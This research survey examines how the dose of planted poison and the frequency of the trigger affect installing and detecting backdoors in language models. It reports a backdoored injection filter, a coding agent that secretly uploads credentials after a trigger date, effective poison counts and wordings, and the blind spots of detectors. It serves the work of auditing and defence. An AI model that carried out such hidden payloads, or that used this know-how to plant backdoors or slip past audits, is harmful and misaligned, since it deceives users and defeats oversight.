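# How the Frequency of a Planted Trigger Affects Its Detection by Different Auditing Methods

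## What trigger frequency means and what an audit can detect

A backdoor is a behaviour, called the payload, that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The model works normally on other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the payload. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the method to BadNets, a 2017 attack in which Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The resulting classifier assigned any image with the patch to the class the attackers had chosen.

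Language models are vulnerable to the same attack. Their developers train them on text from the public web and from outside contractors, and many users download models that a stranger has fine-tuned, or trained further for a narrower job. An audit tries to find a backdoor before it does harm. A trigger can be rare because the training data contains few poisoned examples or because the trigger seldom appears in everyday use. An audit's success may depend on only one of these, so a rarer trigger isn't necessarily harder to find.

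### A backdoor in a prompt filter

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) planted a backdoor in a small language model that labels prompts INJECTION or BENIGN to screen for prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI system ignore its instructions. The clean training set held 546 labelled prompts. Lelle copied 25 of the injections and began each copy with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a phrase that looks like a citation of an internet standard. Lelle then changed the copies' labels to BENIGN and added them to the training data.

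The poisoned filter classified 95.7% of ordinary test prompts correctly, the same share as a filter trained without poison. Both caught 55 of the 60 injections in the test set. When Lelle put the phrase in front of those 60 injections, the poisoned filter let all of them through.

A trigger can be a fixed phrase, but it can also be a writing style, a topic or a date. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 800 backdoored models whose triggers include the word "pls", a Gen-Z writing style and discussion of a named person. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent behaves well until the system clock reaches 2026, then adds a command that uploads the user's credentials without mentioning it in the reply.

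### Four quantities that all go by "frequency"

Poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training data. Poison rate is their share of all training examples. Exposure is the number of times the model trains on poisoned examples, counting repeats, so 100 examples over two epochs (full passes through the data) make an exposure of 200. Trigger prevalence is how often the trigger appears in ordinary use, or in an auditor's test prompts. "Dose" refers to the first three collectively where the difference between them does not matter.

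Each can change while the others stay the same. For example, a company might train a chatbot on 10,000 customer-service conversations, 100 of which an attacker has poisoned with the made-up word "velnor".

| Change to the set-up | All examples | Poison count | Poison rate | Epochs | Exposure | Trigger prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 2 | 200 | 1 prompt in 1,000,000 |
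| Twice as much clean and poisoned data, half the epochs | 20,000 | **200** | 1% | 1 | 200 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 90,000 more clean conversations | 100,000 | 100 | **0.1%** | 2 | 200 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Longer training | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 10 | **1,000** | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| "Refund" as the trigger | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 2 | 200 | **1 in 20** |

In the last row, if one in 20 clean conversations also contains "refund", about 495 conversations pair the word with a normal reply and only 100 pair it with the payload. A common trigger may therefore be harder to plant at the same dose, regardless of how easy it is to find.

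Real experiments seldom separate the four cleanly, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated count from rate in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They put the same 250 poisoned documents into the training data of models of very different sizes. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The percentages alone would make these look like very different attacks.

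Exposure is easier to overlook because many papers leave readers to calculate it. Lelle trained every filter for 200 steps of 16 examples, or 3,200 examples. With 25 poisoned prompts among 571, each poisoned prompt appeared about 5.6 times, which gives an exposure of roughly 140. If the clean set had been ten times larger and the number of steps the same, exposure would have dropped to about 15. Under a fixed training budget, extra clean data lowers both the poison rate and the exposure, so a reader cannot tell from the result alone which one mattered. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) treats poison rate, epochs and learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) as separate parts of what it calls training intensity. Its "aggressive" models have the same 3% poison rate as its default ones, but train at five times the learning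 rate and run to epoch 200.

Prevalence can change without any change to the model. The trigger date in *SilentCall* appears in no honest prompt in 2025, but a year later it appears in every honest prompt that includes the current date. An attacker who uses words as a trigger has to choose between making it specific and making it inconspicuous. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) faced the same choice when they built test models for a US intelligence research programme, as described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. Strings of random words were more specific but more conspicuous, while common phrases drew less notice but could be triggered by users who knew nothing of the backdoor. Prevalence also determines the chance that an auditor's test prompt contains the trigger.

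### Measuring the backdoor and the detector

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Leakage is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears anyway. Pallakonda and colleagues measured both on 1,000 conversations each. These are the counts for their smaller model, next to one that they trained by the same recipe on the clean conversations alone:

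| Model | Payload with trigger | Payload without trigger | ASR | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on clean and poisoned data | 996 of 1,000 | 3 of 1,000 | 99.6% | 0.3% |

Attack success rate (ASR) should be reported with leakage, which is how often the planted behavior appears without the trigger. One of the *ToxScreen* models complied with harmful requests 79% of the time when the trigger was present, but it also complied 45% of the time without the trigger, so the 79% alone overstates the strength of the backdoor. Not all leakage comes from poisoning. Lelle's poisoned filter missed five injections that didn't contain the trigger, but the clean filter also missed five.

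A detector's false-positive rate is the share of clean models, or clean examples, that it wrongly flags. (Pallakonda and colleagues use the same term for leakage.) Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean models scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An auditor who flags everything above 0.6 catches two of the three backdoors with no false positives. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three but also flags one of the four clean models, a false-positive rate of 25%.

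AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random poisoned case scores above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Of the 12 pairs of a backdoored and a clean model here, the backdoored model scores higher in 11, for an AUROC of 0.92.

False positives matter as much as misses. Reese and colleagues found them a persistent problem throughout TrojAI, because a badly trained model that makes consistent mistakes can look much like one with a backdoor. A small sample of clean models can hide the problem. Lelle set the detection thresholds with four clean models, and a detector that wrongly flags half of all clean models would still flag none of the four about one time in 16.

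### What an auditor looks for, and with what

An audit may try to determine whether a model contains a backdoor, find the poisoned training examples, or identify the trigger. NIST groups defences similarly, into model inspection, training-data sanitization and trigger reconstruction. The number of poisoned examples affects these aims differently. Cutting it from 1,000 to 100 leaves fewer examples to find in the data, but the trained model's backdoor may work just as well.

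Discovering the trigger is usually the most demanding of the three. An auditor who has a candidate trigger can test it to confirm the backdoor, but an auditor can also conclude that a model is backdoored without finding the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, counts a trigger as recovered only if the method's top candidate is one of the trigger's own tokens, the word pieces a language model reads. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the piece "ledger" would count, but a near-synonym would not.

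What an auditor can attempt depends on what the auditor holds:

- Outputs only. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), the auditor may send prompts to a hosted classifier but cannot see its weights, its training data, the poison rate or the trigger.
- The weights, meaning the model's parameters. Hughes and colleagues assume this much, plus knowledge of which misbehaviour to worry about. Their auditor has no trusted model for comparison and does not know whether there is a backdoor at all.
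- The weights and the base model from which someone fine-tuned the suspect. Khilar's auditor has both, and about five clean fine-tunes of the same base to show what normal change looks like.
- A matched clean model, trained with the same recipe and data as the suspect minus the poisoned examples. A comparison with the base model mixes the effect of the poison with everything else that fine-tuning taught. A matched clean model removes most of that mixture, but somebody has to train it, which Pallakonda and colleagues consider feasible for the sites that host models and not for ordinary users.
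- The training data, in which the auditor can search for the poisoned examples directly. TrojAI left this case out, because organisations that get their models from third parties often have little or no view of the data.

Audits fall into five broad kinds. Weight analysis searches the parameters for statistical traces of poisoning, often by comparing them with those of a base or clean model. Activation analysis examines the internal values a model computes while processing an input, and checks whether triggered inputs produce different values from other inputs. Dictionary-feature methods break those internal values into a large set of simpler components, one of which may correspond to the trigger or the payload. Trigger recovery looks for the trigger by optimising an input until the payload appears, by testing candidate triggers, or by getting the model to reproduce poisoned text it has memorised.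 Black-box testing sends prompts to the model and examines only its replies.

### Comparing doses fairly

If a detector flags a model trained on 25 poisoned examples and passes one trained on five, the second model may have no backdoor rather than a better-hidden one. Lelle ran almost exactly this comparison. The filter trained with five poisoned prompts had an ASR of zero, because five were too few to install a backdoor, and Lelle's detector gave it practically the same scores as a clean filter. The detector was right that the model had no backdoor, but it missed that somebody had poisoned the data.

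A graph of detection rate against poison count would therefore climb even for a detector that was equally good at finding every working backdoor. Poison count is also a poor measure of how well a backdoor works. In one *SilentCall* setting, four training runs with the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples, differing only in their random seed, had ASRs ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

ASR can itself affect detection, though the evidence is mixed. TrojAI's test of large language models admitted only backdoors with an ASR above 95%, and four teams built detectors that reached an AUROC of 1.0 on them. When Reese and colleagues tried those detectors on 12 models that had missed the threshold, results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In an earlier round on question answering, the typical detector's AUROC was less than 0.05 lower on the weaker backdoors. Twelve models are too few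 to show which outcome is typical, but the drop on them is large enough that a study of dose needs to record ASR.

The remedy is to compare backdoors at equal attack success rate (ASR). Yan and colleagues trained one group of models at a 3% poison rate and another at 0.5%, and stopped training both once ASR reached 70%. Failed installation in one group therefore cannot explain a difference in detection, but poison rate may not be the only cause, because the second group was also trained at half the learning rate.

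Some of this entanglement is probably unavoidable. A model with fewer poisoned examples will often need more passes over them to reach the same ASR, so the comparison is then between a few examples repeated many times and many examples seen once or twice. Models with equal ASR can also differ in how much more probability they give the payload than a normal reply, because ASR only counts how often the payload appears. Leakage should be close to equal as well, because a model that shows its payload without the trigger can be caught just by reading its everyday output.

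## How the dose of poison installs a backdoor

A fair test of a detector needs backdoors that work, so testers need to know how much poison a working backdoor takes. In the largest experiment on this question, Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 language models from scratch. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge general collection.) The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of them were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. The other 36 models, all of the two smaller sizes, were trained on either half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text, and ran each combination of model size, amount of training text and number of poisoned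 documents with three random seeds.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a gibberish payload of 400 to 900 random tokens. To measure the backdoor's effect, the researchers compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the writing was visibly degraded.

The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and failed at every size with 100. Training on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models didn't protect the 13-billion-parameter models. A prediction based on the poison rate would have been wrong, because 100 documents failed when they made up about 0.0014% of the smallest models' training text, while 250 worked at 13 billion parameters at a rate about nine times lower.

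### Density, timing and later clean training

Souly and colleagues also tried a subtler payload, in which the model switches from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They continued pretraining a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, on mixtures of clean and poisoned text. Across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

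Installing the backdoor took somewhat more poisoned examples when they were packed more densely into training batches. At each training step, a model reads a batch of examples, here 1,024, and then adjusts its parameters once. The researchers varied both the share of poisoned examples in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch came up (every step, every second step or every fifth). The frequency of poisoned batches had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data, which would make many examples in one batch partly redundant. An attacker who posts documents on the web will rarely get two into the same batch, so the effect of density matters mostly to people who build test models by mixing in poison densely.

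Training on clean data after the poisoned data weakens a backdoor. For three backdoors that all started with an attack success rate (ASR) near 100%, ASR fell slowly over at least 1,700 clean steps, at different rates. Two models with the same ASR can therefore differ in how well their backdoors survive clean training.

Clean training also made the backdoor more specific to its trigger. In one run with five fully poisoned batches, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that only resembled the trigger. Those mistakes soon disappeared during further clean training, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. An auditor who guesses the trigger approximately may therefore be more likely to find the backdoor in a freshly poisoned model than in one that has since been trained on a lot of clean text.

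### The shape of the curve in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the model read each example once. An automated search for a formula that fits the results produced this one, where β is the poison count and n is the total number of examples:

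ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

The formula gives these values for the smallest and largest datasets:

| Poisoned examples | ASR with 1,000 examples in total | ASR with 100,000 examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

To reach an ASR of 80%, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples in the small dataset and 34 in the large one. The researchers warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation, so these exact values are not very reliable. The overall shape of the curve is more useful, and it shows that ASR rises mostly between 5 and 30 examples and that doubling the count after 50 adds almost nothing.

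*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a similar jump for backdoors that make a fine-tuned model answer a harmful request with "Sure". The share of triggered requests that got this answer rose to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples, and results were similar for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. In some of these experiments, the models also output "Sure" without the trigger. The rate fluctuated widely when there were few poisoned examples and settled near zero at 50 to 100. A partly installed backdoor may therefore activate without its trigger as well as respond unreliably to it.

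The threshold also depends on the learning rate and on where the poisoned examples fall in the training data. When Souly and colleagues planted the German payload in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% ASR from 90 to 20. When the poisoned examples came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, 100 were enough to install the backdoor but 20 were not. Training on 100,000 clean examples after the poison brought ASR close to zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples.

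### A hidden command in a coding agent

*SilentCall* has a more demanding payload, because the agent has to write a working command without mentioning it to the user. Pallakonda and colleagues generated about 9,000 software-engineering conversations and made two training examples from each. The benign copy carries a date before 2026. The poisoned copy carries a 2026 date and one extra command that uploads the user's credentials, but is otherwise identical. Its closing message therefore doesn't mention the upload. After training on these examples, the poisoned models never mentioned the upload at standard settings, whereas the original model, shown the same command in its context, mentioned it in over 90% of its replies.

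The researchers then varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately in 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. They used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones, and trained for two epochs each time. They counted a backdoor as installed if its ASR was at least 90%.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when poison made up almost half of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The paper also argues that the poison rate isn't the deciding factor because installation doesn't rise steadily with it: 22 of 48 runs installed the backdoor at rates of 25–35%, but only 6 of 17 did at 35–45%. That dip is weak evidence because there were so few runs and installation rose overall, from 0 of 18 runs at the lowest rates to 4 of 4 at the highest. The failures at nearly 50% poison are much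 stronger evidence.

Above 750, the result depends heavily on chance. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, ASR ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that differed only in their random seed. Their final training losses (the error that training tries to reduce) were within 0.007 of each other, so a developer watching the loss could not have told which runs had picked up the backdoor.

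The benign examples had a different role. They determined whether an installed backdoor waited for its trigger:

| Benign examples | Runs with an installed backdoor | Of these, leakage of 2% or less | Median leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

Pallakonda and colleagues put the threshold at equal numbers of poisoned and benign examples. When poison did not outnumber benign data, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor did not show the backdoor behavior without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poison outnumbered benign data. But 23 of those 31 come from the bottom row, where poison could never outnumber benign data. Without that row, the split is 8 of 13 against 7 of 27, a much smaller difference in the same direction. The absolute number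 of benign examples may matter as much as the ratio.

### When clean data makes the backdoor stronger

In all these experiments, clean data either left ASR roughly unchanged or, when it came after the poison, reduced it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, however, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where a backdoor doesn't work without clean data.

Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data with no visible connection to the trait. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists and asked it everyday questions.

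The model trained on these 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still had no effect, so extra training time does not explain the change. More poison did not substitute for the clean data either, since training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone never produced more than 4% German answers.

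With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, and fell to zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned. The peak's height is uncertain, since a second set of runs averaged 36.7% German answers at the same poison rate. Those runs peaked when 35% of the data was poisoned.

The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained an image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7. The patch made the classifier call other digits 7 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, that figure rose to 60.5%.

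The clean data has to resemble the poison. In the German experiment, replacing the clean number lists with general instructions and answers left the rate of German answers at 0%. There also has to be enough poison. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists produced no German answers, 500 produced 18% and 1,500 produced 70%. Near that minimum, adding clean data weakened the backdoor. With 500 poisoned lists, the best rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. The researchers link this to batches that contain less than one poisoned example on average. An average of at least one per batch can't be a general requirement, because the 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining experiment were spread far more thinly and still worked.

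Clarke and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples while keeping exposure, the total number of times a model trains on poisoned examples, constant. In most of the other experiments, both change together. Some models trained once on 50,000 different poisoned lists and a million clean ones, and others trained ten times on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, so exposure was 50,000 in both cases and the poison rate was the same. The German rates were similar, at 84% for the single pass and 72% and 77% for two sets of repeated runs. When a paper attributes the outcome to the number of poisoned examples, the deciding factor may therefore be how often the model trained on them.

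### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain their results with ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to data while penalising large weights. In every poisoned list, either the task of continuing a list of numbers or the name Michael could account for the hidden German trait. It is impossible to tell from poisoned data alone which feature is responsible, so the penalty determines how much weight each one gets.

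Let φ be the size of the task feature and s the size of the trigger feature. A network presumably represents a whole task much more strongly than one name, so φ is much larger than s. Each feature's contribution to the response is its size times its weight, which means that a large feature can make the same contribution with a smaller weight. If λ is the strength of the penalty, a contribution b costs a·b² when it comes from the task and c·b² when it comes from the trigger, where

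a = λ/φ² and c = λ/s².

For illustration, the researchers set a = 50 and c = 1,500. The task feature is then about 5.5 times as large as the trigger feature, and the same contribution costs 30 times as much through the trigger. Everyday questions contain no number lists, so only what the model has attributed to the trigger can show up in its answers. The expected share of the trait attributed to the trigger is

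L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with the same task.

With 5,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, c/n_p is 0.3 and c/a is 30, so L is 1/31.3, or about 0.03. The task gets 0.96 of the trait. Adding 100,000 clean lists with q = 1 shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015, because the model now has plenty of evidence that the task alone does not go with German. L rises to 1/1.315, or 0.76. The same calculation for other mixtures gives:

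| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Share attributed to the trigger (L) | Share attributed to the task | Measured German answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | at most 4% |
| 400 | 100,000 | 0.21 | less than 0.01 | 0% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 | less than 0.01 | 18% |
| 1,500 | 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 72% |

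The model's only assumption about the German rate is that it rises with L, so L does not predict the rate itself. The measured rate rises much more abruptly than L does. A gradual strengthening of the link between trigger and payload could therefore look like a sudden jump in behaviour.

The models' internal values fit this picture. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training had moved these values in the direction that an instruction to speak German would move them. In a model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the shift was 100 units for prompts with Michael's name and 51 for prompts with other names, although the finished model answered neither kind of prompt in German. In the model trained on the mixture, the shift for prompts with Michael's name was 600 units.

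The regression implies that poison alone never works, but Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. The regression also puts the best poison rate at 50% when q = 1. A peak at 30% requires q to be about 0.18, which is low for clean lists so similar to the poisoned ones.

Even so, the regression suggests why missing clean data produced opposite results in the two experiments. A model that associates the payload with the task, rather than with the trigger, will show it whenever the task comes up. *SilentCall* tested its models on the same kind of coding requests it trained them on, so when there were too few benign examples, the payload appeared without the trigger. The German experiment tested on everyday questions unrelated to number lists, so a model with the same faulty association seemed to have no backdoor. An auditor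 who knows what the fine-tuning data was should therefore look for a leaky backdoor by testing the model on similar tasks.

The same reasoning may reconcile these results with the finding that clean data hardly matters. Once the last term in the formula is close to zero, adding clean data has almost no further effect. General pretraining text contains a vast amount of writing without the trigger, and the Llama fine-tuning sets always included one refused harmful request for every poisoned one, so both probably had enough contrast between clean and poisoned examples from the start.

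### Agents poisoned during pretraining

An attacker who poisons pretraining data to control a finished agent faces another obstacle, because the developer will train the model further on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor could survive this training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent through three stages of clean training, using example answers, human preferences, and trial and error on tasks with checkable results. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website.

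The headline ASR of 92.7% is for the largest model, where the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". It counts a prompt as a success if the payload appeared in any of 32 attempts. In a single attempt, the payload appeared 50.9% of the time. The any-of-32 measure makes sense for an attacker who gets many chances, but it isn't comparable with the other ASRs here. With a rare trigger, a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, the ASR was 10.5% for any of 32 attempts and 1.8% for one.

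The more common trigger therefore gave the stronger backdoor at the same poison rate. This suggests that a trigger's prevalence may affect the backdoor's strength, but the two tests also used different tasks. The file paths appeared in requests to set something up, where downloading a script is natural, while the punctuation marks appeared in unrelated tasks such as checking the age of some files.

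The wording of the poison also mattered. Most earlier attacks show the model sample conversations in which the trigger leads to the payload. Hu and colleagues got much better results from ordinary-looking documents that state the rule as a fact, such as a note about a software update. With the file-path trigger and a 4-billion-parameter model, the documents reached 92.7% and the sample conversations only 3.2%.

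The study does not settle whether the number of poisoned documents or the poison rate matters. All the main runs used the same amount of text, so count and rate rose and fell together. When the researchers lowered the dose for the largest model and the rare trigger, ASR over 32 attempts fell from 20% at a 0.1% poison rate to 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents and 1.4% with 2,500. A few other runs kept the count at 50,000 and varied the amount of text, but they also varied the model size. ASR was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, with a single run each. Neither count nor rate explains the order of these three results, and differences between seeds could explain much of the variation.

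The study shows that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough to install a backdoor. All five runs with 250 documents ended with an attack success rate of 0%. Those documents had to teach the model a specific command that would survive further training, whereas the earlier 250 only had to make a model produce gibberish straight after pretraining.

Clean training sometimes even made the trigger work more often. For the largest model and the rare trigger, average ASR over 32 attempts rose from 0.4% after pretraining to 13.1% after training on example answers. The pretrained model's ASR was probably low because the model had not yet learned the chat format in which the researchers tested it. An auditor who tests only the pretrained model could miss a backdoor that will work in the finished agent.

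### What the threshold means for an audit

The amount of poison that works varies enormously between payloads:

| Payload | Stage of the poisoned data | Little or no effect at | Strong effect at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter accepts injections | Fine-tuning | 5 | 25 |
| Model replies "Sure" | Fine-tuning | about 20 | 50 |
| Model writes gibberish | Pretraining | 100 | 250 |
| Model answers in German after training on number lists | Fine-tuning, with 100,000 clean lists | 400 | 1,500 |
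| Agent uploads credentials | Fine-tuning | under 750 | about 1,000 in many runs |
| Agent downloads and runs a script | Pretraining | 250 | about 500,000 |

An auditor who finds 200 poisoned documents in a dataset therefore can't tell from that alone whether the model has a backdoor, because that depends on the payload and on training details the auditor may not know, such as the learning rate.

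For most of these payloads, installation is closer to all-or-nothing than gradual. In *SilentCall*, the poison count affected whether a run installed the backdoor, but not how strong an installed backdoor was, so a study that compares detection at 1,000 and 3,000 poisoned examples may be comparing backdoors of nearly equal strength. Doses near the installation threshold are more informative, but they need several seeds each, because an average ASR of 50% there can mean that half of the models have a strong backdoor and the rest have almost none. The agents poisoned in pretraining are a partial exception, since many of their ASRs are far from both 0% and 100%.

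A model's behaviour may change abruptly as the dose of poison rises, even if the link between trigger and payload grows gradually inside the model. In that case, an audit of the weights or activations might catch a dose too small to affect the output. The German experiment offers some support for this, since internal values had shifted in a model that never answered in German. The result for Lelle's filter with five poisoned prompts is evidence against it, since the detector could barely distinguish that filter from a clean one.

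Clean data also complicates audits of training data. An auditor who fine-tunes a model on a suspicious batch alone can miss a backdoor. This test would have found nothing in the German lists, although the same lists produced a strong backdoor in a larger mixture. A better test would add clean examples of the same task, ideally the ones the developer intends to use.

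## Weight analysis: statistics, drift from a base model and retraining tests

A model's weights are the same whether or not its input contains a trigger, so an auditor can examine them without guessing the trigger. How often the trigger appears in test prompts therefore doesn't affect this kind of audit. The dose of poisoned examples in the training data may matter, because those examples affect the model only by changing its weights during training.

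### Learning from other models

Yan and colleagues tested a meta-classifier, a classifier whose inputs are models, using the winning design from the Trojan Detection Competition. They trained 100 models, half of them with backdoors, and reduced each layer's weights to their minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation. They then trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, on 80 of these models to tell backdoored from clean, and used the other 20 to tune it. To audit a suspect model, they computed the same five statistics for each of its layers and gave them to the forest.

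The meta-classifier was then tested on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, half of them backdoored. It classified all 70 clean models as clean and caught 69% of the backdoored ones. The 69% pools models with poison rates from 1% to 10%.

A meta-classifier can only recognise changes like those in the models it was trained on. A higher dose could even make a backdoor harder to find, by moving the weights further than in any of those models. Yan and colleagues give this explanation for why their meta-classifier often missed aggressively trained models.

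### Measuring drift from the base model

A drift audit compares the suspect model with the base model it was fine-tuned from. Subtracting the base model's weights removes what the two models share, which is nearly all of their content. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), Zhong and Raghunathan find the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights and flag prompts that activate those directions unusually strongly. This worked perfectly on five backdoored models. Without the subtraction, it still worked on two of the five, but on two others it flagged only 6–7% of triggered prompts, a lower rate than the 10% of clean prompts it flagged by mistake.

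One measure of drift is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, which compares two collections of numbers. For any cut-off x, let F(x) be the share of the base model's weights that are no larger than x, and G(x) the same share for the suspect. D is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

Suppose a tiny layer has five weights:

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
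|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Suspect | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

At a cut-off of 0.1, F is 4/5 and G is 1/5, a gap of 0.6. No other cut-off gives a larger gap, so D is 0.6. D ranges from 0 for identical collections to 1 for collections that don't overlap.

An auditor can calculate D for each weight matrix and use the largest value to summarise the model. Harmless fine-tuning can also raise D, so the result means little until the auditor compares it with clean fine-tunes trained for about as many steps.

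D ignores which weight has which value, so if fine-tuning had swapped the base model's first and last weights, D would be 0 although the layer would behave differently. D also can't exceed the share of weights that changed, so a backdoor that alters 1% of a matrix can raise it by at most 0.01, however large the alterations are. The Euclidean norm of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, avoids both problems. It is 0.53 for the suspect in the table and 0.99 for the swap.

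### Why drift should slow after installation

Training changes each weight in proportion to how steeply the loss falls as that weight moves. When the model assigns a low probability to the payload in a poisoned example, the loss is high and the example changes the weights a lot. Once the model has learned the payload, the same example barely changes them.

A model with a single weight shows the effect. Let w be a weight that only the trigger switches on, and let the probability of the payload on a triggered input be

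p = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − w)).

Before training, w is 0 and p is about 2%. The loss on a poisoned example is −ln p, and its slope with respect to w is −(1 − p). Each poisoned example therefore raises w by η(1 − p), where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.5 and we treat the steps as continuous, then after an exposure of n,

(w − 4) + e^(w − 4) = 0.5n − 3.98.

Solving this for several exposures gives:

| Exposure | Weight w | Payload probability with trigger | Push from the next poisoned example |
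|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 16% | 0.42 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 82% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 98% | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 10.2 | 99.8% | 0.001 |

The first 10 poisoned examples move the weight by 4.0, while the 900 after the hundredth move it by only 2.5. An auditor measuring drift should therefore see a large difference between doses below and above the installation threshold, and a small one between two doses well above it. In this model p depends only on w, so two equally strong backdoors show the same drift whatever dose produced them, and a smaller dose would make a backdoor harder to find only by making it weaker.

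The biggest omission is clean data. Clean examples without the trigger don't change w, but in a real network they change millions of other weights, and the auditor sees only the total change. This background drift can keep growing after the backdoor's own drift has slowed, particularly if the developer adds data or trains for longer. Poison rate could then affect detection even at a fixed count and exposure, because the same backdoor drift is harder to detect against more background drift.

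The sketch also assumes plain gradient descent. Most language model training uses optimisers such as AdamW, which scale each step by the size of recent gradients and can keep weights moving when the loss is small. Finally, the sketch assumes that the model eventually learns the poison. Poisoned examples that the model never fits keep a high loss and continue to change the weights, so a failed attack may also leave a trace in them.

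### Weight changes in poisoned prompt filters

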